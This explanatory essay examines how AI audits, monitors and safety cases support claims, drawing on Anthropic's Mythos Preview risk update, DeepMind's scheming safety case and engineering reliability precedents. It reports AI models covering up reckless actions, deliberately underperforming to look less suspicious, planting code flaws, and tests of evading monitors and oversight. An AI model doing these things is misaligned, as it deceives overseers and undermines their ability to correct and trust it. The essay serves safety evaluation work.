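For many kinds of problem, researchers can check whether an audit would catch it by training a model to have the problem and asking auditors to examine the model. These models are called model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Some of the audited models should have no planted problem, because otherwise an auditor who flags every model would get a perfect score. The audit should also be blind, meaning that the auditors do not know which models have a planted problem or what it is. Auditors who know there is something to find may search for longer than they would before an ordinary release.

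Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's report on the risks from Mythos Preview, includes the results of several such exercises.

| Models with a planted problem | Who audited them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 model, extensively optimised to make the problem hard to discover | Human investigators | Found |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models instructed to show odd behaviours | Automated auditor | Found 7 out of 10 |
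| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models, trained with realistic variants of the normal process | Automated audit and a brief human review | Rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to hide it | A human with an automated auditor | Found all three and flagged neither of two benign models |
| One model that inserts flaws into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed |

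Combining these figures into a single detection probability would be a mistake, because the models, the auditors and the difficulty all differ. Even the cleanest figure, 7 out of 10, comes from a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. In the constructed example, detection rates in that range would put the chance of a problem after a clean result anywhere from 3.5% down to 0.4%.

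The successes also resemble a real assessment less than they seem to. The automated audit rated the four Sonnet 4 models as worse than comparison models without the planted problem, but a developer assessing a new model has no version of it that is known to be sound. The brief human review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models. The Sonnet 4.5 models were not trained to hide what they were doing. The auditors found the problem in one of the two exercises where the builders tried to make it hard to find.

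More exercises would narrow the range but not remove the main limitation, which is that researchers can plant only the problems they have thought of. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a naturally occurring one, because training it into the model may leave traces, or harder to find, if its builders knew how the auditors work. The measured rate applies to the planted problems, so the developer needs a further argument that a real problem would resemble them.

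Anthropic uses another Claude model to read records of what Mythos Preview does inside the company and flag suspicious actions. The current version of one of its monitors caught 100% of a set of artificial transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Which result better predicts how the monitor would perform against Mythos Preview depends on whether the model could come up with that strategy. Anthropic argues that it probably could not without being told about the monitor's weak points. The monitor caught 14 of 15 kinds of attack that a model had generated, which supports this argument.

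### The assessment of Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the update in April 2026, when it was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and research and had released it to a small group of customers. The update concludes that the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". This conclusion rests on the judgements that the model would probably not attempt actions such as sabotaging safety research or planting security flaws to help later models, and that monitoring and security would probably catch or stop most attempts.

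The assessment behind the judgement about attempts did not come back entirely clean. Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to get around obstacles in difficult tasks, and earlier versions occasionally seemed to cover them up. But Anthropic found no sign of coherent misaligned goals or of other tendencies that would raise the risk much further. The update lists three possible explanations:

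1. The model has no such hidden tendencies.
2. It has them and concealed them during the assessment.
3. It has them, but the assessment did not bring them out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the first explanation is correct. How strongly the findings support this conclusion depends on how probable they would be under the other two explanations, and the update gives no figure for either.

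Anthropic thinks concealment is unlikely because Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. But a model that wanted to hide its goals would have a reason to fail this test. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview can probably tell that these tasks are evaluations, and says it cannot rule out sandbagging without fine-tuning the model on them. In one transcript from a different evaluation, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious.

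Anthropic reasonably replies that scores on the secret-task tests have followed a plausible upward trend across model generations, so a sandbagging model would have had to work out what score would fit that trend, probably without writing down its reasoning. This argument is weaker for two related tests, which measure whether a model can keep a password secret and whether it can take an action at a chosen low rate, because the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better on both. Anthropic calls this surprising but still considers deliberate underperformance unlikely.

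The same tests of secrecy also support the judgement about monitoring, since a monitor works better against a model that cannot hide what it is doing, so the two judgements are not independent. To use invented figures, suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. If there is a further 5% chance that the secrecy tests are misleading, which would make both judgements wrong, the figure rises to about 6%.

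Anthropic relies mostly on records of its employees' real work with the model to address the possibility that the assessment missed a hidden tendency. These records are better evidence than another set of artificial scenarios because real work gives the model no test to recognise. The most concerning behaviour in the early stages came to light through internal use rather than the evaluation suite, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the model posed when it first deployed it internally. Because the earlier tests had failed to reveal the problem in full, this case supports using evidence from internal use instead of relying on tests alone.

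Real use also provides many more responses to check than a test does. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model was dishonest about the reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses. At that rate, a test with 10,000 responses would have less than a 2% chance of containing even one example.

Evidence from real use also has gaps, because employees rarely create the strange or hostile situations in which some problems appear. For those situations, Anthropic relies on its alignment audits and an experiment in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaved well only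 because it had recognised a test, so the probability of detecting such a model this way is unknown. The company also did not use the technique in its most realistic audits.

The update gives good reasons to think that Mythos Preview has no hidden goals that it pursues consistently across its work. Anthropic already had some reason to expect this, based on earlier models and what it saw in training, and hiding such goals through months of daily use would take more skill than the model has shown. The update gives much weaker reasons to think that the assessment would have found a narrower problem. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a similar view in a July 2026 critique, accepting much of Anthropic's conclusion but finding little evidence that the assessment was reliable.

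The model that Anthropic's audit missed is an example of such a narrower problem. Anthropic points out that a model like it would do no harm under the company's current working practices, because nothing in them triggers the behaviour, and that its monitoring detects the behaviour when it occurs. This is a fair defence of the conclusion for now, but it would no longer hold if employees began to use a new tool that kept the same memory file across sessions. A change of that kind should therefore prompt a new assessment, even if the model stays the same.

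## What did the tests in DeepMind's scheming safety case support?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims while people inside the company used it. In April 2026, outside reviewers published a detailed criticism of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. With both documents, an outsider can follow each step from a test score to a claim about deployment.

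The case is about two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about one's own deployment, such as which tools and permissions one has, and to use them. As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
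2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if the model would need both abilities and lacks at least one, but the tests bear only on whether it lacks one. To support the claim that it would need both, DeepMind drew on a comparison with human employees and on the research literature. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found that the cited papers show situational awareness matters for safety, but not that a "basic" level is the right threshold. One of those papers also discusses ways alignment can fail without situational awareness.

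Since lacking either stealth or awareness would be enough, moderate evidence about each can add up to a fairly strong case. For example, if someone were 70% sure that the model lacks stealth and 70% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two judgements were independent, they would be 91% sure that it lacks at least one. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both, because they thought a model with only one might do harm. A stealthy model without awareness might find what it needs to know in its prompt, and an aware model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. In the example above, the probability that the model lacks both is only 49%. It therefore matters a great deal whether a schemer would need both abilities, and the test scores cannot settle that question.

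### Sixteen tests

In each of the five stealth tests, the model must pursue a given objective without an overseer noticing. In one, it handles customer support tickets and could resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules. The testers compared its scores with those of people who did the same tasks. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results.

| Stealth test | What it measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reviewers' view of the evidence |
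|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Concealing an action over several steps | Low success rate | Useful support for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth |
| Classifier evasion | Getting prohibited content past a monitor | Low success rate | Useful support |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Breaking rules covertly during a long task | Low success rate | Limited support, since poor planning would produce the same result |
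| Oversight pattern | Avoiding human oversight | About 35%, similar to people | Weak evidence against the claim |
| Decision sabotage | Influencing a person's decision unnoticed | About 44%, similar to people | Weak evidence against the claim |

DeepMind acknowledged that its human baselines came from very few people and were noisy. This matters less for the three tests on which the model did badly, because a model that does worse than ordinary people also does worse than the best ones. On the other two, the model did about as well as the people in the sample, and a small sample is weak evidence of how much better a top human would do. A random sample of five people, for example, has only about a 5% chance of including anyone from the most skilled 1%.

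The eleven situational awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular environment, and change that environment to reach a goal. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it must modify a configuration file to finish its task. The other two involve repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs.

Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at each test and reported that it solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. It failed all 50 attempts on eight of the awareness tests, which is good evidence that its success rate on each is below about 6%.

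The score also depends on what counts as solving a test. Google counted two of the eleven awareness tests as solved, but if the model failed every attempt at eight, it must have succeeded at least once on the other three. A single success was enough for the cybersecurity challenges in the same report, and by that standard the awareness score would have been three out of eleven. The safety case describes its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", which gives a reader no reason to prefer one score to the other.

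Google's conclusion relied more on the awareness tests than on the stealth tests. In discussing what outside testers had found, *Gemini 2.5* attributes the low risk of severe harm to the models' limited situational awareness. Relying on the awareness tests is understandable, since the model had matched people on two of the stealth tests, but it means the conclusion depends mostly on whether the eleven awareness tests measure what they are supposed to.

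### Moderate and weak confirmation

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. For each ability, they asked three questions about the evidence:

- **Proxy validity:** do the tests reasonably represent the ability?
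- **Benchmark performance:** do the results reliably show that the model does badly on these tests?
- **Transfer:** do the results show that the model lacks the ability in a form that would matter in deployment?

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
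| Transfer | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the tested behaviours, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. Weak support means that the likelihood ratio is not much above 1, and the claim may still be probable on other grounds. A reader who already doubted that a model from early 2025 could scheme like an expert could reasonably still doubt it, but mostly for reasons other than these tests.

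The reviewers gave no numerical likelihood ratios because they considered the inputs highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. The two who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. They recommended doing it only if there is time. Their advice seems right for this case, because nobody knew the detection probability.

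The awareness tests scored worse on proxy validity because many of them overlap. A model that never checks its settings would fail all nine configuration tests for the same reason, so the ninth failure adds little evidence beyond the first. The reviewers estimated that the suite contains about three distinct tests. DeepMind's account of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking out new information, but the suite mostly tests whether a model will remove a restriction that blocks its task. Poor tool use or a lack of persistence could also explain the failures.

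Google's detailed results suggest that the nine configuration tests are not quite equivalent to a single test. Among the awareness tests, the model did best on Disabled Tool, where it succeeded in 42% of attempts at changing the configuration to give itself access to more tools. It succeeded at least once on only three awareness tests, so it must have scored zero on at least six of the other eight configuration tests. If all nine were equally hard, a model that passes one 42% of the time would almost never fail another 50 times in a row. The tests must therefore differ in some way, perhaps in how hard it is to find the right setting.

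This does not help DeepMind's argument much. The result on Disabled Tool shows that the model can sometimes realise that it needs to change its own configuration. Its failures on other tests may therefore come from poor searching or planning rather than a lack of awareness. If so, better planning could be enough for it to pass those tests, and developers are working hard to improve planning.

### From the tested model to the deployed system

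A deployed model is part of a larger system, which the reviewers divided into eleven components, including the software that organises the model's work, its memory, its access to tools, the monitors and the people who approve its actions. They said DeepMind tested only the language model itself. This is a little unfair, since Google reports giving the model scaffolding that helped it plan and reflect on its progress. But the awareness tests mostly took place in a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its situation over weeks of work with a lasting memory.

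The rest of the system can also give the model information or access that it failed to obtain for itself in the tests. For example, an employee might paste a description of the company's network into a prompt, or give an agent broader permissions than its task requires. The model's test scores could therefore be accurate but still be weak evidence of what the whole system could do.

The reviewers also point out that DeepMind used no technique to detect sandbagging, and that a model with even modest strategic awareness could hide that awareness by underperforming. DeepMind could reply that the model would need some of the abilities being tested to do so, and that a model trying to look harmless would probably not have matched people on two stealth tests. This makes it less likely that the model underperformed on every test, but it could still have underperformed on some.

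*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* later showed that Gemini models sometimes recognise tests. When they did, they usually behaved more safely but sometimes worse. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set to provoke them. These tests measured what the models tended to do rather than what they could do. The results make DeepMind's worry about evaluation awareness more realistic, but they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro underperformed in 2025.

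The reviewers also objected more generally that testing a system from the outside cannot establish the failure probabilities of around one in a billion that are typically required of systems that could cause severe harm. To support such a figure with 95% confidence from trials alone, testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. This objection would be decisive if DeepMind had treated its 50 attempts as a sample of how often the deployed model would cause a disaster. But DeepMind made an inability argument, which infers from a model's failure at an easier task that it would fail at a harder one. Similarly, we don't need billions of trials to know that someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. The inference requires the tests to be easier than causing severe harm through scheming in deployment, and this was one of the least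 certain parts of the argument.

### How the claim changed its scope

The reviewers found that the conclusion varied from one part of DeepMind's paper to another.

| Where it appears | What it says about the model |
|---|---|
| Abstract | It is "almost certainly incapable" |
| Main text | The concern is severe harm "via scheming" by a model used inside the company |
| Diagram of the safety case | It "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" |

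The diagram omits "almost certainly" and does not limit the claim to scheming. It also refers to "AI model X in deployment Y", although the tests covered particular models and the paper described the deployment only loosely. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

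Leaving out "via scheming" changes which events would count against the claim. The reviewers describe a scenario in which an engineer lets a coding agent work on important systems, a colleague approves its changes without noticing a flaw, and a large part of Google's cloud service fails. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this. The outage would be outside the scope of a claim about scheming, but it would count against a claim about any severe harm, and a model that failed all sixteen tests could still cause it.

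The reviewers understood the diagram's broad wording to be intentional. On their account, the safety case relies on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. This interpretation makes the diagram more coherent, but it also turns part of the case into a control argument.

The reviewers also objected that "even if it was misaligned" is untestable. This objection is weaker, because the phrase means that testers should assume the worst about the model's aims and test only what it could achieve. The stealth tests did this by giving the model a harmful objective. Testers can't be sure that a model would try as hard for an assigned objective as for one of its own, but that is a doubt about elicitation rather than a reason to remove the phrase.

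### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the premise about oversight?

In the diagram, the claim that a model would need top human-level stealth rests on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offered two counterexamples to the premise.

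In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change, and no stealth was needed to get past them.

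Read literally, the premise is false if the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm. The outage meets the reviewers' definition, which sets a threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount, so it illustrates how oversight can fail but isn't a counterexample by the reviewers' standard. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it is unclear whether even the CrowdStrike outage would qualify. Because the safety case didn't define severe harm, DeepMind could accept or reject the counterexample after the fact.

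The supporting argument was narrower than the premise in the diagram because it concerned people who try to sabotage or take over a company. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. The reviewers briefly mention a closer case, in which a trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately concealed unauthorised positions despite ordinary oversight, and the bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008.

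DeepMind could still reply that the trader was unusually skilled, since its argument makes an exception for the most skilled people. But unless DeepMind defines "top human-level" in advance, it can put every successful saboteur in that category, and no incident could count against its argument.

The accidents do weaken the narrower argument, because they show that a harmful change may need little concealment. If reviewers can miss an honest mistake in an important update, they can also miss a deliberate flaw that looks like one. We can't tell from the accidents how often they would miss it, because we hear about the changes that caused disasters but not about the far larger number that reviewers caught or that did no harm.

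If reviewers caught 99.9% of dangerous changes (an invented figure), a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. An employee would probably lose their job long before the thousandth attempt, whereas engineers might treat a model's failed attempts as ordinary bugs and let it continue. DeepMind's paper had noted that AI agents may have more opportunities than people to cause harm and may therefore need less stealth.

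The incidents refute the broad premise under a reasonable definition of severe harm. They give a reason to doubt the narrower premise but don't refute it. Barrett and colleagues had considered DeepMind's case as a possible component of their trial case, and the warrant they dropped from that trial case was also about oversight.

### Research paper or basis for a decision?

DeepMind's authors were open about many of these weaknesses. Of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' list, the authors had already identified ten. Five concerned oversight:

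- A model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that people cannot understand.
- It might act too quickly for people to intervene.
- It might have more opportunities than a human employee.
- People might oversee AI less closely than they oversee one another, especially if it produces large amounts of code.
- Commercial pressure might discourage the company from providing equally strong oversight.

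The other five concerned the tests. The authors acknowledged that both sets might be too hard or too specific to represent real scheming, that poor elicitation or sandbagging might have lowered the scores on either set, and that the human baselines were weak. They also released the tests publicly, which the reviewers praised. The authors still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers complained that the authors neither estimated the risk from the remaining defeaters nor explained why it was acceptable.

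How serious this omission is depends on what the paper was for. The reviewers applied the standards they thought appropriate for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether Google had used the case to make one. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, but the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks, described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument about stealth and awareness, but said tests in this area had no explicit criteria for accepting risk because the methods were so new.

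If the case was exploratory research, as these statements suggest, some of the reviewers' demands were excessive. The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. Two contain the objections to the tests and to the assumptions about oversight. In the third, they argue that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as whether it controls changes between versions and whether anyone has checked that the model did not tamper with the testing software. A company should provide such evidence before relying on a safety case, but a research paper about new tests can reasonably leave it out.

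Even if the argument was exploratory in 2025, Google's policy is now to infer acceptable risk from missing abilities, and the reviewers' stricter standard is appropriate for that inference. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, lists stealth and situational awareness together as a "Tracked Capability Level". If a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms.

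The policy's tracked level also requires less stealth than the safety case's threshold did. A model must be able to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms", which a person of ordinary skill might manage, so a model could fall short of the best humans and still not be below the tracked level. If Google used the 2025 stealth tests to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was below that level, the model's human-level scores on two of them would be a warning, and the claim that it was below the level would again depend mainly on its poor situational awareness.

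### What would invalidate the case?

DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover the "immediate successors" of the tested models for up to four months. Google ran the tests on a preview version labelled 03-25 and applied the result to versions up to 06-17, about twelve weeks later if the labels are dates. The reviewers criticised the four-month limit because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. An update that greatly improved the model after a month would have made the case unreliable long before the four months ended.

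This is a particular problem for a claim about stealth and awareness, because the skills behind stealth and awareness also make a model more useful. Customers want an agent that understands its environment, plans ahead and anticipates how people will react. The company is therefore working to create some of the abilities that its safety case relies on the model not having. For this reason, the reviewers argued that the case should state which observed behaviour would make it invalid and which changes to the model or its deployment would require a new assessment.

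Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, solved three of the eleven awareness tests, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It solved one of four stealth tests, although the text of the same report refers to five. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of five. Without knowing which test is missing, we can't tell whether the newer model did better or worse. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then reported further gains on misalignment for Gemini 3.1 Pro but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold, and gave no detailed results. Outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing how consistent a model would have to be.

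DeepMind could have written conditions into the 2025 case that would make it lapse, such as a model succeeding in more than 10% of attempts on any three awareness tests, staff giving the model a memory that lasted between sessions, or records of internal use showing the model changing its own permissions without instruction. These limits would be no less arbitrary than the thresholds DeepMind chose. But if they had been fixed in advance, anyone with the detailed scores could have checked whether the case lapsed when Gemini 3 Pro solved a third test.

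## What can be claimed about systems that testing cannot cover?

DeepMind tested particular versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and extended its conclusion to their immediate successors. Safety claims often go beyond the tests, as this one did, and they can do so in three ways. They may cover failures too rare for testers to see, deployment conditions outside the tested range (the models, tools, tasks and conditions that the tests covered), or systems that do not exist yet.

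### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. If they see one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

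The rule limits what tests alone can establish. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give one failure per billion hours as an example of the failure rates that extreme risks require. Testers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to support that figure.

An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would accumulate three billion hours of testing in about four months. But if a million deployed copies each failed once in a billion hours, there would be a failure about every six weeks. The more copies a developer deploys, the lower the failure rate per copy has to be to keep total failures down. The tests also need to cover the full variety of real use, since a million copies doing the same task provide little more evidence than one.

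Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), worked out how well a clean record predicts the future. If an analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the chance of getting through another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing has, on that evidence alone, only an even chance of getting through the next year. To be confident about a period much longer than the test, the analyst needs some other reason to believe the system is reliable.

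In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined a popular way around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers can have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that a disaster requires both to fail together. If each version fails in one hour out of 100,000, independently of the other, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Confirming the failure rate of each version takes about 300,000 hours of testing. But engineers can't assume the failures are independent, because separate teams may make the same mistakes. Confirming by observation that joint failures are that rare would take about 30 billion hours. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when it multiplies a model's failure rate by its monitor's to estimate how often both will fail.

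Aircraft software nevertheless has a very good record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Engineers achieve this with code reviews, static analysis and testing, supported by a detailed understanding of how the software works. That understanding can justify believing that the software contains no dangerous faults. Barrett and colleagues mention theories that link the probability that a system has no faults to its reliability.

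Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from design evidence, that a program has no dangerous fault, and that in the other 10% of cases it fails at some unknown rate. The program then runs for a year without a failure. If the rate is high, the program would probably have failed already, and if it is low, the program will probably not fail soon. Even the worst-case rate therefore leaves only about a 2.6% chance of a failure in the next year. With the same test record but no design evidence, the risk would be 50%.

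AI developers can't use this route now because nobody has good grounds to be 90% sure that a large language model has no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual black-box methods, such as random testing and red-teaming, give very low confidence. They also warn against assuming that developers can reach high reliability by trying harder with everyday methods, because critical systems need different methods of development and justification.

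An inability argument, such as DeepMind's, avoids this arithmetic, provided that the tests really were easier than causing the harm.

### Conditions outside the tested range

Bloomfield and Rushby trace aircraft accidents to failures in the requirements. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the airflow. More hours of testing against the same requirements would not necessarily have exposed this omission.

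Nuclear engineers try to cover untested conditions by setting a worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit the reactor building. If they can show that the plant survives this "design basis" event, they do not have to test every smaller one. This argument assumes that no credible event is worse and that smaller events affect the plant less. AI developers would struggle to justify either assumption. There is no agreed scale for ranking prompts from mild to severe, and a model may refuse a blunt request but comply with a politer one.

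Engineers can also restrict what the system can do. A reactor's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and intervenes if they leave a safe region. It needs no detailed model of the core. Similarly, a developer could give an AI purchasing agent an account that holds $100 and has no overdraft. The agent could then lose at most $100 of the company's money from that account, whatever prompt it received. Testers would have to check the account instead of the agent's behaviour under every condition. This works only for harms that such a limit can capture. A spending limit would not stop the agent from leaking a customer's address or signing a bad contract.

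Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from a system's design to arguments from probability where both are available. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer could estimate the probability that a meltdown would bring the fuel into an explosive arrangement. It is much more convincing to show that the core does not contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion, because that covers every kind of meltdown, including those nobody has imagined.

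### Systems that do not exist yet

Barrett and colleagues classify systems by epistemic access, by which they mean the means people have of evaluating a claim in time to inform a decision. It depends on whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it. They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Example | What supports the claim | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists and people can test it directly | A simple electronic timer | Measurements, tests and operating experience | Whether the answer is right, within a stated tolerance |
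| 2. The system exists, but people cannot test it exhaustively | A current language model | Tests within a limited range, similar systems, components, and mature theories of extrapolation | Part of the answer, with explicit doubt about the rest |
| 3. The system does not exist yet but is of a known kind | The next version of an aircraft | Predecessors, component tests, mature theory and established practice | Whether the argument is reasonable in the light of precedent and theory |
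| 4. The system is unprecedented | A superintelligence | Analogies, historical base rates and theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the process by which experts reached agreement |

Regime 3 shows that people can reasonably make claims about systems they have not tested. Licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions about plants and vehicles that exist only as designs. They compare the design with its predecessors, review tests of its parts, and use theories that have predicted the behaviour of similar designs. For example, a bridge engineer can calculate whether a new span will bear a load because the theory of how steel bends has worked on thousands of other bridges.

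Barrett and colleagues give a next-generation system as an example of regime 3, but the next frontier AI model only partly fits that regime. It has predecessors, often with the same basic design. Component evidence is harder to find, since developers do not assemble a model's dangerous abilities from parts they can test separately. No mature theory predicts which abilities a larger model will have. Developers can accurately forecast a model's average error during training and still not know whether it will be able to break into a company network. A claim about the next model therefore has less support than a claim about the next aircraft, but more than a claim about superintelligence.

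Every regime in the table allows some evidence, but the evidence supports the claim less directly further down. Tests in regimes 1 and 2 examine the system itself, while those in regimes 3 and 4 examine a theory from which the claim about the system is inferred. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers of such inferred claims focus on the theory's idealisations, checking how far each one departs from the truth and whether anyone has argued that the departure is small enough.

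### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Nobody could test this safely, because triggering the reaction even once would have been catastrophic. Hans Bethe soon concluded that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, with much larger future bombs in mind.

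A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if the heated region gains energy from fusing nitrogen faster than it loses energy. The region loses energy mainly through fast-moving electrons, which radiate as nuclei deflect them. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the region cools and the reaction dies out, however hot the bomb first made it.

The physicists lacked good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. They thought that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures, and that a further process, in which electrons pass energy to light, would add to the losses.

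This claim about the atmosphere concerned an untested event, but people could still have refuted it without setting off a bomb, because it followed from claims about particles that experiments could test. The argument would have failed if an accelerator experiment had shown nitrogen fusing much faster than the assumed maximum. It would also have failed if physicists had found an error in the theory of how electrons radiate, which they could test in other ways.

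A safety factor of 1.6 is small, however. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. The American Castle Bravo test in 1954 later showed that able physicists could overlook an important reaction, though in a different calculation. The bomb released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

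The chance that a safety argument is wrong can easily exceed the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the risk given such a mistake is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Independent checks of the argument would then reduce the risk estimate far more than adding another decimal place to the calculation.

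AI safety cases have little theory that could play the role energy conservation plays in physics. Physicists can list the ways a hot gas gains and loses energy and put a limit on each. Nobody can yet do that for the ways a model might gain a dangerous ability. This kind of argument is much more feasible for safety claims about the computer running the model, such as whether it has any physical connection to a network.

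### Results that must last until the next test

AI developers usually deal with successor models by testing at intervals and assuming that nothing important changes in between. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms. It also required new tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

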